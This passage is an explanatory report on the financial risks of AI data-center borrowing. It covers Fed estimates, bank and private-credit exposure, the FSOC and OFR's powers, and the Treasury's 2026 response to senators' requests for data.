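"Undiscounted" means that a dollar due in 2046 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% and repays it in equal installments over 20 years. It will pay $872 million a year, or $17.4 billion in all, but its balance sheet at the start shows a debt of only $10 billion, which excludes future interest. If the company instead signs a 20-year lease with the same payments, the Fed's total includes the full $17.4 billion, making the lease look 74% larger than the loan. Leung found payment schedules and lease terms running from one year to 30, so the effect ranges from very small for chips that arrive next spring to large for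 the longest leases.

The guarantees are also counted at their maximum, though a company that guarantees $10 billion may never pay anything. If it has a 10% chance of having to pay, and would then owe half the maximum on average, its expected cost is $500 million.

Adding the sums can also count the same money twice. At Meta's Hyperion campus, Beignet Investor owes bondholders $27.3 billion, and Meta's guarantee of about $28 billion protects that debt. The bondholders can't collect both in full. The $3 trillion may also include both Nvidia's order for parts and Microsoft's order for the finished chips, although Nvidia would pay for the parts with Microsoft's money.

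Leung is right that calling these obligations hidden debt is misleading, but they are not harmless. Payments on about 96% of the $3 trillion fall due even if nothing goes wrong, and a good part of the lease commitments will become reported liabilities over the next few years as the leases start.

The obligations also matter to lenders, because developers borrow against them. The Fed concluded that the largest technology companies might absorb losses in a downturn and that their exposure could be much greater than their balance sheets suggest. That would help lenders to a weak developer at the expense of Meta's or Nvidia's shareholders. This arrangement also makes many apparently separate loans depend on the same seven companies.

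### What do the banks have at stake?

The largest US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to five kinds of borrower: large technology firms, data center developers, SPVs for advanced computing, private credit vehicles and utilities. The total includes loans to Microsoft and to electricity companies whose customers are mostly households and ordinary businesses. Banks have therefore lent less to risky data center projects than headlines about $1 trillion of exposure to AI can suggest.

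At the end of 2025, the four biggest US banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, together had more than $12 trillion of assets and about $1 trillion of shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Fed's exposure is at most 8% of the big banks' assets, but roughly equal to the equity of the top four.

Banks would never lose the whole amount. Suppose large technology firms and utilities owe $600 billion of it, and the banks lose 1% on that and 15% on the other $400 billion. The total loss would be $66 billion, less than 7% of those four banks' equity. That would be an expensive year for the banks, but not a banking crisis. The banks would be threatened only if they also lost heavily on debt owed by Microsoft and the utilities, or if they had losses elsewhere at the same time.

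The Federal Reserve called the banking system sound and resilient. Its annual stress test, which estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession, covers these exposures. Banks reported capital near record levels, according to Yicai, but they had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate loans and bonds, which lose value when long-term rates rise. The Fed's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of its May 2026 report, warned that such losses could lead lenders to offer less credit. Higher rates have therefore weakened some of the AI companies' lenders as well as making it harder for the companies to borrow.

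### Who holds the riskiest debt?

The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (BDCs) and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data center debt. BDCs are investment companies that lend mainly to small and midsize businesses and sell shares to the public. These investors would react to losses in quite different ways.

High-yield bond funds hold bonds with low credit ratings. Many let investors withdraw their money any day, though the bonds may take much longer to sell at a fair price. Of the four kinds of holder, these funds come closest to fitting the senators' idea of a run.

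Some BDCs let investors cash in their shares only at set times and up to a limit. These BDCs were already under pressure before the autumn sell-off. According to Yicai's summary, they were still restricting withdrawals while investors took out more money than they put in. The restrictions prevent a sudden sale of loans, but they also stop investors from getting their money out when they want it. Net withdrawals leave a BDC with less to lend when a neocloud needs to refinance.

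A life insurer can wait longer, because it owes most of its money years from now and many customers pay a penalty for leaving early. But it has less room for losses on the loans. The Fed found that life insurers' leverage was high by historical standards. An insurer that owes $95 for every $100 it owns becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 5% of their value.

The Fed lists the types of institutions that are exposed, without giving amounts. The list confirms the senators' suspicion that much of the risk lies outside banks, but it doesn't show whether life insurers, for example, hold $20 billion of the riskiest debt or $200 billion.

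### What the Fed's survey can show

For each report, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also ask people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks they think matter most over the next 12 to 18 months. The share who named AI has almost tripled in a year. The November 2025 percentage comes from *Fed survey* (2025) by WICPA, an accountants' association in Wisconsin, and the other two come from EconoTimes.

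| Report | People surveyed | Share naming AI | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 23 | 30% | 7 |
| May 2026 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| November 2026 | 23 | 87% | 20 |

With so few people, each answer moves the result by four or five percentage points, but the latest increase is too large to come from one or two people changing their minds. If half the group had named AI again in the autumn, the number would have been 11 or 12 instead of 20.

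The survey measures what people in finance worry about, not how likely it is to happen. They read the same news and talk to one another, so the 20 answers are not independent. "AI" also covers several dangers. In 2025 those who named it mostly worried that the mood in the stock market would change. By the autumn of 2026 they also mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks and complex financing, so the 87% doesn't measure worry about data center debt alone. Yicai reports that the group chose cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt as the shocks that would do the most damage.

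The survey is better evidence of how prepared lenders are. They are less likely to be caught unprepared by a danger that 20 out of 23 professionals already have in mind. Some have presumably begun to charge more or lend less, but they can prepare only for losses they can locate.

### What Barr said about the gaps

Federal Reserve Governor Barr warned in Milan on November 16 that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides" (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). An investor who can't tell which fund has lent to a failing neocloud may pull money out of all of them.

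Barr was less worried about direct losses. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he thought the debt behind the boom was still limited and that the largest banks had enough capital to stop losses from spreading. Hyperscalers' total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecommunications companies in the broadband boom that began in 1995. The Fed's report adds that the hyperscalers' cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

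Barr was more concerned about hedge funds, whose borrowing could force them to sell quickly after a sharp fall in prices. Their leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. The Bank of England had raised the same concern in July.

Barr also said that hyperscalers and chip companies have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups that buy from them, an arrangement known as circular financing. The investors could afford to lose that money, but the start-ups could not operate without it, and Barr said they would eventually need paying customers to replace it. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raised the related concern that circular financing makes it hard to gauge real demand.

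### The loans that banks cannot see

Several Fed officials worried at the interest-rate meeting of October 27 and 28 that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure" through credit lines to private credit funds and other complicated links. On December 3, International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) drew attention to the minutes of that meeting. The concern did not come from a new study, and the minutes include no estimate of the missing exposure.

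A bank is indirectly exposed when it lends to another lender. Suppose a private credit fund raises $2 billion from investors, borrows $1 billion from a bank, and lends all $3 billion to AI data centers. The bank records its $1 billion as a loan to a fund, not to AI. The bank is well protected because the fund's investors lose their money first. If the data center loans lost 30% of their value, the investors would lose $900 million and the bank would lose nothing. The bank would lose money only if the loans lost more than two-thirds of their value.

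This protection makes indirect loans safer than direct ones, but the bank may have other connections to the same project. It may have lent to the developer, promised the SPV a credit line and financed the utility that supplies the power. Each loan may look safe to the person who approved it, but they could all go bad in the same month. A supervisor would need to trace the fund's own loans to see the bank's total exposure to the project.

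Banks' credit commitments to other financial institutions passed $2.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Most of this money probably has nothing to do with AI, but if 5% of it went to AI, that would be $140 billion. Part of that would already be in the Fed's $1 trillion figure, which includes private credit vehicles, so adding the two figures would count that part twice.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model different futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Such a model can estimate how far AI revenue or share prices might fall. To work out who would then be unable to pay, the staff would need to know who has lent to whom.

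### How much of the senators' request does this meet?

The senators asked the OFR to collect data from the lenders so that regulators could work out where losses would fall. The Fed has since supplied much of the overall picture by measuring how fast the debt is growing, estimating the large banks' exposure and naming the kinds of investor that hold the riskiest part. In January, the senators had to rely on Morgan Stanley forecasts and press estimates for most of this information.

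The Fed did the most work where information was easiest to get. Cape Fear Advisors could reproduce the $3 trillion figure because it comes from seven companies' public filings. Those filings describe borrowers and guarantors, but the senators had asked about lenders. The estimate of bank exposure is closer to what they wanted, because outsiders could not have calculated it from public accounts. However, it doesn't separate safe borrowers from risky ones, and it covers only banks.

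Private credit remains the largest gap in the data. The Fed acknowledged that private deals make total advanced computing debt hard to measure, so the $1.1 trillion is a minimum. For insurers and private funds, it has not published the kind of detail the senators wanted the OFR to demand: who holds which loans, how much they borrowed to buy them and when that borrowing falls due. If Anthropic stopped paying rent on its chips, a regulator with only the Fed's report would know that life insurers might lose money, but not which ones or how much.

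## What powers do the council and its research office have?

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the OFR demand most of the details that the Fed's report left out, but it gives the FSOC much less power to act on what the OFR finds.

### What the council can do

The act requires the council to identify risks to US financial stability and respond to emerging threats. The risks include those that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace", according to the council's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. So the council can study Meta or OpenAI, although neither is a financial company. The act has no procedure for a "formal investigation". As Treasury Secretary, Bessent sets the council's agenda, so he could probably have started one without a vote.

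If the council finds a danger, it can recommend by majority vote that a regulator adopt stricter rules for a financial activity, but it must first ask for public comment. The regulator can refuse if it explains why in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) notes that the council used this formal power only once in its first 15 years, in 2012, for money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts. If no regulator has the authority to act, the council can ask Congress for a new law, but Congress has never acted on such a request.

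The council's strongest power is designation, which puts a "nonbank financial company" under the Federal Reserve's supervision and extra safety rules. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The Treasury Secretary must be in that majority, so Bessent could block a designation that the other nine members supported. The members must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten US financial stability. They must consider several factors that troubled the senators, such as heavy borrowing, off-balance-sheet exposures and reliance on short-term funding. The council has designated four companies, all of which had lost the status by 2018.

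The council can designate a company only if financial activities account for at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets. Meta earns its money from advertising, Nvidia from chips and CoreWeave from renting out computing power, so the council can't designate any of them. It also can't cap Meta's borrowing, forbid OpenAI to sign a lease or make Nvidia set money aside for its guarantees. It can comment on accounting standards, which matter for off-balance-sheet obligations, but can't change them.

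The council could affect AI borrowers indirectly, through their lenders. Suppose bank regulators followed its advice and doubled the shareholders' money that a bank must use to fund a $1 billion loan to an SPV, from $80 million to $160 million. If shareholders expect a 12% return and the bank's other funding costs 5%, the loan would cost the bank another $5.6 million a year, and the bank would have to charge about 0.56 percentage points more interest to cover it. Some borrowers would then turn to private credit funds, about which regulators have less information.

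### How the OFR can compel data

Federal law lets the OFR demand "periodic and other reports" from any financial company, but only to assess whether the company, or a market it takes part in, threatens financial stability. The council can require the reports, or the OFR's director can do so after consulting the council.

The law therefore allowed the director to start collecting data on AI debt without Bessent's approval. But the OFR is part of Bessent's department, the president can dismiss its director at any time, and the office has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022. Lincoln Foran was performing the director's duties by December 2025, according to minutes from the FSOC (2025).

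The law (U.S. Code) explicitly counts banks and insurers as financial companies. Other companies generally count if at least 85% of their revenue comes from financial activities such as lending and investing. Before demanding a report from a regulated company, the Office of Financial Research must coordinate with the company's regulator and rely on that regulator's information "whenever possible". To collect data regularly, it must also write a rule specifying the data.

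The director can issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the OFR needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the regulator. If a company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

The table applies these rules to the groups in the senators' letter and to the AI companies. The answers for the last three groups are less certain than those for banks and insurers because they depend on what each company does.

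| Group | Can the OFR demand data? | Where must it look first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Yes | Bank regulators |
| Insurers | Yes | State insurance regulators |
| Private credit funds | Almost certainly, because their business is lending | The Securities and Exchange Commission, if it oversees the fund or its manager |
| Real estate investment trusts | Probably, if they mainly lend; probably not, if they mainly own buildings | Often no financial regulator, though many trusts publish accounts |
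| AI companies | Generally not, though a subsidiary that mainly lends might count | Usually no financial regulator |

SPVs are harder to classify. An SPV that only holds loans looks like a financial company, while one that owns a data center looks like a landlord. The OFR could often avoid having to classify an SPV by getting the information from its lenders, because it can require them to report the value of each asset, the names of the other parties and everyone's rights and obligations. For example, an insurer might have to report how many Beignet bonds it holds, what they are worth and how Meta's guarantee protects them. But the OFR would learn little from lenders about a take-or-pay contract between two technology companies, unless someone had lent money against it.

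The senators would not have seen most of the answers. The OFR can share companies' data with the council's member agencies but needs the council's permission to give it to anyone else. It could still publish totals, such as the amount of risky data center debt that life insurers hold. Employees who have seen companies' data generally can't work for a financial company for a year afterward.

### The repo precedent

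The OFR has already used these powers to uncover a large amount of hidden lending in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day, so it is in effect a short-term loan with the securities as collateral. Regulators had records of individual loans in three of the repo market's four segments, but not in the fourth, where two parties arrange loans directly, without a clearing house or an outside custodian. Hedge funds borrow heavily this way.

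*Ongoing Data Collection of Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions in the U.S. Repurchase* (2024), the OFR's final rule on these loans, explains the danger. Regulators couldn't see a large part of the repo market's activity when it came under stress in September 2019 and March 2020. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, it had repo deals with 75 firms, many of which reportedly didn't know the nature of its total exposure. Lenders to a data center developer with many SPVs could be in a similar position.

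The main steps, according to the rule, the OFR's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data* and the OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, were:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | The FSOC first calls for a permanent collection of repo data |
| February 2022 | The FSOC supports getting better data on the missing segment |
| January 2023 | The OFR proposes a rule, after a pilot |
| March 2023 | The comment period ends, with more than 30 letters |
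| May 2024 | The OFR publishes the final rule |
| December 2024 | Data collection begins |
| June 2025 | A second group of companies reaches its deadline, with waivers for some |

The OFR's first data arrived 23 months after the proposal and almost three years after the council's 2022 statement. The rule covers companies with more than $10 billion of such borrowing and guarantees. The OFR expected the first group to include about 40 companies and the collection to capture more than 90% of the volume. Each company reports 32 facts about every outstanding loan every day, according to an OFR fact sheet (2024).

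The OFR's budget document for fiscal 2027 reports that the collection revealed more than $5 trillion of repo, on top of the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. They had been missing about two-fifths of the lending they can now see.

### How long would AI debt take?

If Bessent had agreed to the senators' request on February 13, 2026, and the OFR had moved as fast as it did after the 2022 statement, the first data would have arrived in December 2028. Morgan Stanley's spending forecast ends that same month, so regulators would have received the data after most of the borrowing was done. At that pace, a collection started in December 2026 would produce its first data in October 2029.

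Data on AI debt would be easier to collect than repo data in one respect, because the loans last for years and companies could report them quarterly instead of daily. But AI deals vary more than repo loans do, with different leases, guarantees and layers of debt, so the OFR would first have to define which loans count. A $10 billion threshold might also miss a lot of the debt, because many insurers could each hold a modest amount of the same bonds.

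A one-time request would be faster. The OFR could ask the 40 largest private lenders to list the data center loans they held on a single date, and subpoena any that refused. That might take six months to a year, though a lender could argue in court that the OFR had to write a rule first. Congress could also pass a law requiring the OFR to collect the data, as a later bill proposes.

### A much smaller research office

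The OFR has far fewer people for such work than it had when it wrote the repo rule. Kutler (2026) reports in *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* that the office's staff fell from 205 in January 2025 to 109 by the end of September, mostly because employees accepted offers to resign. On March 2, 2026, less than three weeks after the senators' deadline, the Treasury told the remaining staff that more layoffs were coming. It still aimed for a staff of 72, including two lawyers from elsewhere in the Treasury.

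The OFR's budget fell from $100.5 million in fiscal 2025 to an estimated $85.5 million in 2026 and $62 million in 2027. The 2027 drop reflects the end of about $23.5 million in one-time costs of shrinking the office, such as severance pay. Without those costs, the office has about $62 million in both years, 38% less than in 2025. The cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, because fees on large financial institutions pay for the office, as Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) points out.

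Under the planned cuts, the research center's budget falls by 42% between fiscal 2025 and 2027, compared with 21% for the data center. But employees told Government Executive that departures in 2025 had already left only a few people on the data team. The OFR also closed a platform, launched in 2023, on which the council's member agencies could analyze data together. Such a platform would have been useful for tracing a loan from a bank to a private fund to an SPV.

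The FSOC itself has always been small because it relies on its members' staff. On September 29, 2026, it approved a budget of $9,337,069 for fiscal 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The budget covers the council's office at the Treasury and the office of its independent insurance expert. In fiscal 2024, the council had $11 million and the equivalent of 36 full-time employees.

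### A higher bar for designation

On March 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose new guidance on designating companies. The guidance would replace the Biden administration's 2023 version and restore much of the 2019 version from Trump's first term. It was still unfinished at the council's July meeting, where Treasury staff also reported on the council's AI working group, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

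Under the proposal, the council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market, and would consider a single company only if that failed. It could notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask what the regulator planned to do about it by a certain date. Before designating a company, the council would give it and its regulators a chance to fix the problem.

The proposal would also redefine a "threat" to financial stability as something that could severely damage the economy. The 2023 version required only that a threat could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The council would also adopt Bessent's view that rules holding back economic growth can weaken stability.

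The council would have to show that the benefits of a designation justified its costs, taking into account how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. Suppose the failure of a large private credit firm would cost the economy $100 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $300 million a year. If the firm has a 2% chance of failing each year, supervision is worth $1 billion a year and passes the test. If the chance is 0.2%, supervision is worth $100 million a year, which is less than it costs.

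Some of the proposed changes would make it harder to act on AI debt, but the council would also add asset valuations to its list of weaknesses to watch. It also warns in the proposal that complex and opaque markets make risks harder to assess. Both concerns apply to the data center boom.

### The argument over a narrower council

Bessent argued in the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* that the council should look first at practices across markets instead of singling out firms. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks, added that a cost-benefit analysis would help show whether bank-style regulation would reduce the risk. As a private lawyer, he had worked on the insurer MetLife's challenge to its designation, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very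 high' bar for nonbank designation*.

The consumer group Public Citizen and two other organizations replied in *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the council has no authority to regulate activities. It can only advise regulators, who may ignore it. The groups also objected that the costs of supervision are much easier to calculate than the benefits of avoiding a crisis, and that firms can look healthy until just before they fail, as Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank did. In the example above, a regulator who mistook a 2% chance of failure for 0.2% would leave the firm unsupervised.

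The critics are right about the limits of advice, but the council had not been using its power to designate companies anyway. Its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, though its charter required quarterly meetings, according to the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a group of inspectors general who audit the council. Officials explained that they had not selected any company for designation. Most of that period fell under the Biden administration. The power may still have discouraged some firms from taking risks, as Public Citizen argues, but it probably deters them less the longer it goes unused.

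Starting with activities makes some sense for AI debt, because the loans are spread across many lenders and no single designation would cover most of them. But the council would need data from across the market to find the dangerous practices, and the administration was shrinking the office that collects it.

Republicans who wanted to abolish the OFR in 2025 said it duplicated other agencies' work. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, defended it in a letter to congressional leaders. The repo collection supports the defenders, since no other regulator had those records. The Fed's November report partly supports the Republicans, because it shows that another agency can measure much of the AI debt, though not private credit in detail.

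Much of the council's work depends on its chair's priorities. In July 2025, Warren asked Bessent to have the council study how private credit connects to the rest of the financial system and design a stress test for it. "He did not do so," she wrote in May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Bessent, Atkins on How President Trump's Deregulatory Agenda has Exacerbated* (2026).

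## How did the Treasury respond?

The Treasury seems to have answered the senators within two weeks, without agreeing to investigate. On February 4, 2026, nine days before their deadline, Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee about the council's annual report. Rep. Foster told him that the reply to the House Democrats' November letter was "insufficient, dismissive and dangerous to our economy". According to the captions of C-SPAN's *Treasury Secy. Bessent Testifies on U.S. Economy* (2026), Foster added that Senate Democrats had received a similar reply. He said the Treasury acknowledged in it that the subject was part of the council's job, but gave "zero specifics" about what the council was doing.

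The captions are garbled in places and Foster gave no date for the senators' letter, but the timing and subject suggest it was the January 22 letter. Neither side appears to have published the reply. In June, Warren and Blumenthal said the Treasury had "failed to confirm that it would move forward", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). That fits Foster's description, since the Treasury could acknowledge a duty without promising an investigation. The Treasury probably replied by letter without giving the yes or no answer the senators had asked for.

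Foster also asked how many people were studying circular financing and off-balance-sheet entities, and when they would report. Bessent began to say it was a job for all the agencies. When Foster pressed him for a number, Bessent said he could answer 2,000, but that it "wouldn't be correct" because some people might spend an hour a day on it and others 80 hours a week. He offered to send a written answer. Foster asked for more detail than an official had given in the earlier reply.

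Bessent did not name a team, a report or a date, though he could have. A headcount would have been hard to give because the council borrows most of its staff from its members.

### The AI working group

The senators had addressed their request to the council's AI working group. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official in charge of the council's staff, gave the group three objectives on December 11, 2025, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's minutes:

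1. Help the council's member agencies use AI in their own work.
2. Find rules that discourage financial institutions from using AI responsibly.
3. Assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability.

AI debt falls under the third objective, although Skinner did not name it. The possible concerns she listed included dependencies in credit, energy and supply chains, along with market integrity and the labor market.

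Some descriptions of the group's work are narrower. National Mortgage Professional's *FSOC* describes the monitoring task as watching for weaknesses that arise as the financial sector adopts AI. For example, a bank could lose money because its AI model approves bad loans. AI debt is a separate danger, because a bank that uses no AI could still lose money by lending to CoreWeave or to a data center that nobody needs.

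When Bessent introduced the group publicly later that day, he mostly talked about its second objective. He warned against "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and encouraged the agencies to remove regulations that might discourage financial companies from experimenting with AI. He announced a series of meetings with industry in 2026 that would cover potential risks to financial stability, among other topics. He did not mention how AI companies were borrowing.

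### Bessent's testimony

Bessent gave almost the same opening statement to the House committee on February 4 and the Senate Banking Committee on February 5. He named AI as one of the council's four priorities, along with the market for US government debt, cybersecurity and modernizing regulation. In *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, he promised to promote the responsible use of AI while "closely monitoring emerging risks", but did not specify any risks from AI debt.

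He spent much of the statement arguing against what he called "regulation by reflex". He said regulators had too often acted like "a hazmat cleanup team", arriving after a crisis instead of preventing it, but he also warned that trying to remove every risk would bring "the stability of the graveyard". He said the council should find weaknesses that could lead to a crisis and encourage companies to fix them before it recommends new rules.

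By that standard, the senators' request for data seems reasonable, since they had not proposed a new rule. But Bessent said that earlier annual reports had described nearly every major market as a vulnerability, and that the council was now "tuning out the white noise". He may have considered AI debt part of that noise, or thought his staff could watch it without a special investigation.

Most of the reported questions about AI concerned its use in finance. Rep. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts objected that the council's 2024 report had warned about AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, while the 2025 report focused on removing regulatory obstacles. Bessent replied that unexplained credit decisions "could be a concern" but that the council did not consider them a priority for financial stability.

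Sen. Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked about a "sandbox", in which banks could test AI for a limited time under lighter rules. Bessent called it a "very interesting option", according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking* (2026). He told Rounds that there was still much to learn and that the agencies wanted to introduce AI gradually. FedScoop's article covers both hearings but includes no exchange about AI debt. It leaves out Foster's exchange, so it may also have left out one in the Senate.

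### What the council heard in March

The closest thing to a substantive answer came on March 25, 40 days after the senators' deadline, at a closed session of the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury's public summary, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026), refers to "the implications of increased investment in artificial intelligence". The council's minutes give a fuller account.

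Skinner told the members that investors had not yet agreed on how much revenue AI would bring in over the long term, and that the boom in data center financing "raised questions about leverage". She said hyperscalers had so far mostly paid for their buildings out of their own cash flow but might be starting to combine public and private debt. The council's Systemic Risk Committee recommended that the council monitor debt-like obligations "that might not be fully visible on balance sheets", as well as the growth of hyperscalers' debt.

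The committee had therefore cautiously endorsed two of the senators' main concerns. The phrase "may be starting" was already out of date, because Meta had announced the Hyperion deal five months earlier. The recommendation covered only hyperscalers, although the senators had expected neoclouds to fail first. The minutes record nothing about neoclouds in the discussion of AI.

Monitoring is also much less than the senators asked for, because public records don't show which insurers and private funds hold the debt. Lincoln Foran of the OFR attended the meeting, but the minutes of the AI discussion record no proposal to use his office's power to compel data.

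Skinner reassured the members that the wider credit market was calm. She pointed out that the main indices of credit default swaps had not spiked, which suggested that investors did not expect widespread defaults. The senators had relied on the swaps of individual companies, and both they and Skinner can be right. If an index averages the prices for 125 companies and one company's price rises by 500 basis points, the index rises by only 4. A calm index is therefore good evidence against a general crisis but little evidence about a few heavily indebted AI companies.

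### How safe are the banks' loans to private credit?

At the same meeting, Luke Pettit, the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions, explained why he thought banks were well protected from losses in private credit. He said a typical private credit loan equals about 45% of the borrowing business's value, and banks supply about half of that money. For a business worth $100 million, a fund would lend $45 million, including $22.5 million borrowed from a bank. The business would have to lose more than 77.5% of its value before the bank lost anything. Banks also secure their loans to a fund against many of its investments, so one bad investment would rarely hurt them.

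The calculation works for ordinary corporate loans, but data center deals can have much less equity to absorb losses. Equity made up only about 2% of the financing for Anthropic's chips. Suppose a fund lent $98 million against $100 million of equipment and borrowed $49 million of that from a bank. The bank would start to lose money once the equipment had lost more than 51% of its value, unless the borrower had repaid part of the loan or a guarantor such as Broadcom covered the shortfall. A 51% fall in the value of chips within a few years is much easier to imagine than a 77.5% fall in the value of a whole business.

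Pettit conceded that regulators did not know exactly how much banks had lent to private credit firms, though he thought banks' regular reports to regulators could serve as a rough guide. He called the lending modest compared with banks' total assets. He also said that life insurers were investing more in private credit and that the Treasury had seen no material cause for concern so far. The senators could have cited his remark about the unknown amount to support their data request.

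Pettit also raised a danger that the senators had left out, which was that AI might succeed. Investors feared that AI would take customers from software companies, which are private credit's largest group of borrowers, at about 22% of its assets. That is nearly three times the share of loans that Aldasoro and colleagues found had gone to AI companies, though the two figures come from different data. Funds could therefore lose money on software companies if AI does very well, as well as on data centers if it disappoints. Pettit thought any losses would fall mainly on the funds' own investors and not on banks.

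After the briefing, members discussed the links between banks and private credit funds. Bessent said the financial system remained "resilient and poised to support economic growth". Warren wrote in a letter, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Bessent, Atkins* (2026), that by May he was reportedly holding a "flurry" of meetings to assess private credit. She called this a "belated yet tepid acknowledgment of risk".

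### Four roundtables about using AI

The industry meetings Bessent had promised in December took place as four roundtables from March to May. Banks, insurers, asset managers, technology companies and regulators attended. The roundtables covered AI strategy and governance, efficiency, cybersecurity and risk management, and finally financial stability and economic security.

For example, the second roundtable, on April 7, covered AI uses such as investment advice, reports of suspected money laundering and memos on the credit risk of corporate borrowers, according to U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). Participants asked for flexible rules and better coordination among federal regulators. They also said generative AI was difficult to check with older methods for testing financial models. The Treasury planned to use what it learned to recommend ways to "address barriers to innovation",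 and to help the AI working group monitor risks from AI adoption.

The last roundtable, on May 19, had the title most relevant to concerns about AI debt. But the Treasury's summary of the whole series, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), does not mention how AI companies borrow. Participants emphasized AI's potential to raise productivity and to fight fraud and cyberattacks. Skinner argued that outdated rules make financial companies reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can endanger financial stability.

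She has a point, since a bank that can't use AI to detect AI-assisted fraud may be less safe. But the roundtables brought together the kinds of institutions that lend to data centers, and the Treasury apparently asked them how they use AI rather than how much they have lent to AI companies.

### The council's later meetings

The council met three more times by the end of September. It devoted its closed session on May 6 to market resilience, companies that process financial transactions, and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026). AI did not have its own agenda item, although the working group on market resilience also covers credit markets.

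On July 15, Treasury staff briefed the council on the AI working group and the roundtables. According to the Treasury Department, they also discussed "AI implications for the labor and capital markets" in their quarterly review of the financial system. That could include AI debt, but the Treasury gave no details.

*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* reports that the quarterly review on September 29 covered trends in stock and debt markets. Treasury's account of the meeting does not mention AI companies or their debt, although hyperscalers had been selling bonds at a record pace. It repeats Bessent's phrase from March, "resilient and poised to support economic growth", almost word for word.

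| 2026 | Event | Use of AI in finance | AI companies' debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 4 and 5 | Bessent's testimony | Main AI subject | Foster asked, and Bessent gave no specifics |
| March 25 | Council meeting | Not the focus of the AI briefing | Yes, with a recommendation to monitor it |
| March to May 19 | Roundtables | Main subject | Absent from the closing summary |
| May 6 | Council meeting | No agenda item | No agenda item |
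| July 15 | Council meeting | Yes | Possibly, under "capital markets" |
| September 29 | Council meeting | Not mentioned | Possibly, under debt markets |

The public summaries are short, so the council may have discussed AI debt more than the table shows. For example, the senators could not have learned the details of the Systemic Risk Committee's recommendation from the council's summary of the March meeting, but the minutes include them.

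The council doesn't appear to have met again or published its 2026 annual report by early December. Staff presented plans for the report in July. The council approved the previous year's report on December 11, so the new one could soon show whether the council's monitoring has produced any results.

### The draft that Treasury analysts wrote

On July 6, NOTUS's *Internal Report Warning About the Dangers of an AI Bubble* revealed that career Treasury analysts had drafted a report covering many of the dangers the senators described. The draft was intended for Bessent, Fed chair Kevin Warsh and other financial regulators, though the analysts expected the public to read it eventually. They had finished it weeks earlier and were waiting for formal approval.

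The analysts compared AI with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s and found that AI companies are more closely tied to the rest of the economy than dotcom companies were. They thought the industry depended heavily on a few companies, private financing and expensive infrastructure. If growth fell short or financing became scarce, the damage would reach banks, hedge funds and private lenders, as well as chipmakers, cloud providers and utilities. Electricity shortages, supply problems and geopolitical tensions could also halt the boom.

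They also found reasons for calm in the leading AI companies' profits, healthier balance sheets, maturity and less speculative share prices. They therefore expected a less immediate crash than the one in the early 2000s, with spending cuts, nervous investors and weaker economic growth.

The analysts largely agreed with the senators about how widely the damage could spread, but they were much less alarmed about its speed than the senators, who had warned of runs and hurried sales. Regulators have more time to find weak lenders in a slow decline than in a run, but a slow decline could still do harm. The analysts noted that ordinary investors have a smaller stake in the AI boom than they had in the dotcom boom, so more of the losses would fall on large institutions that other parts of the financial system depend on.

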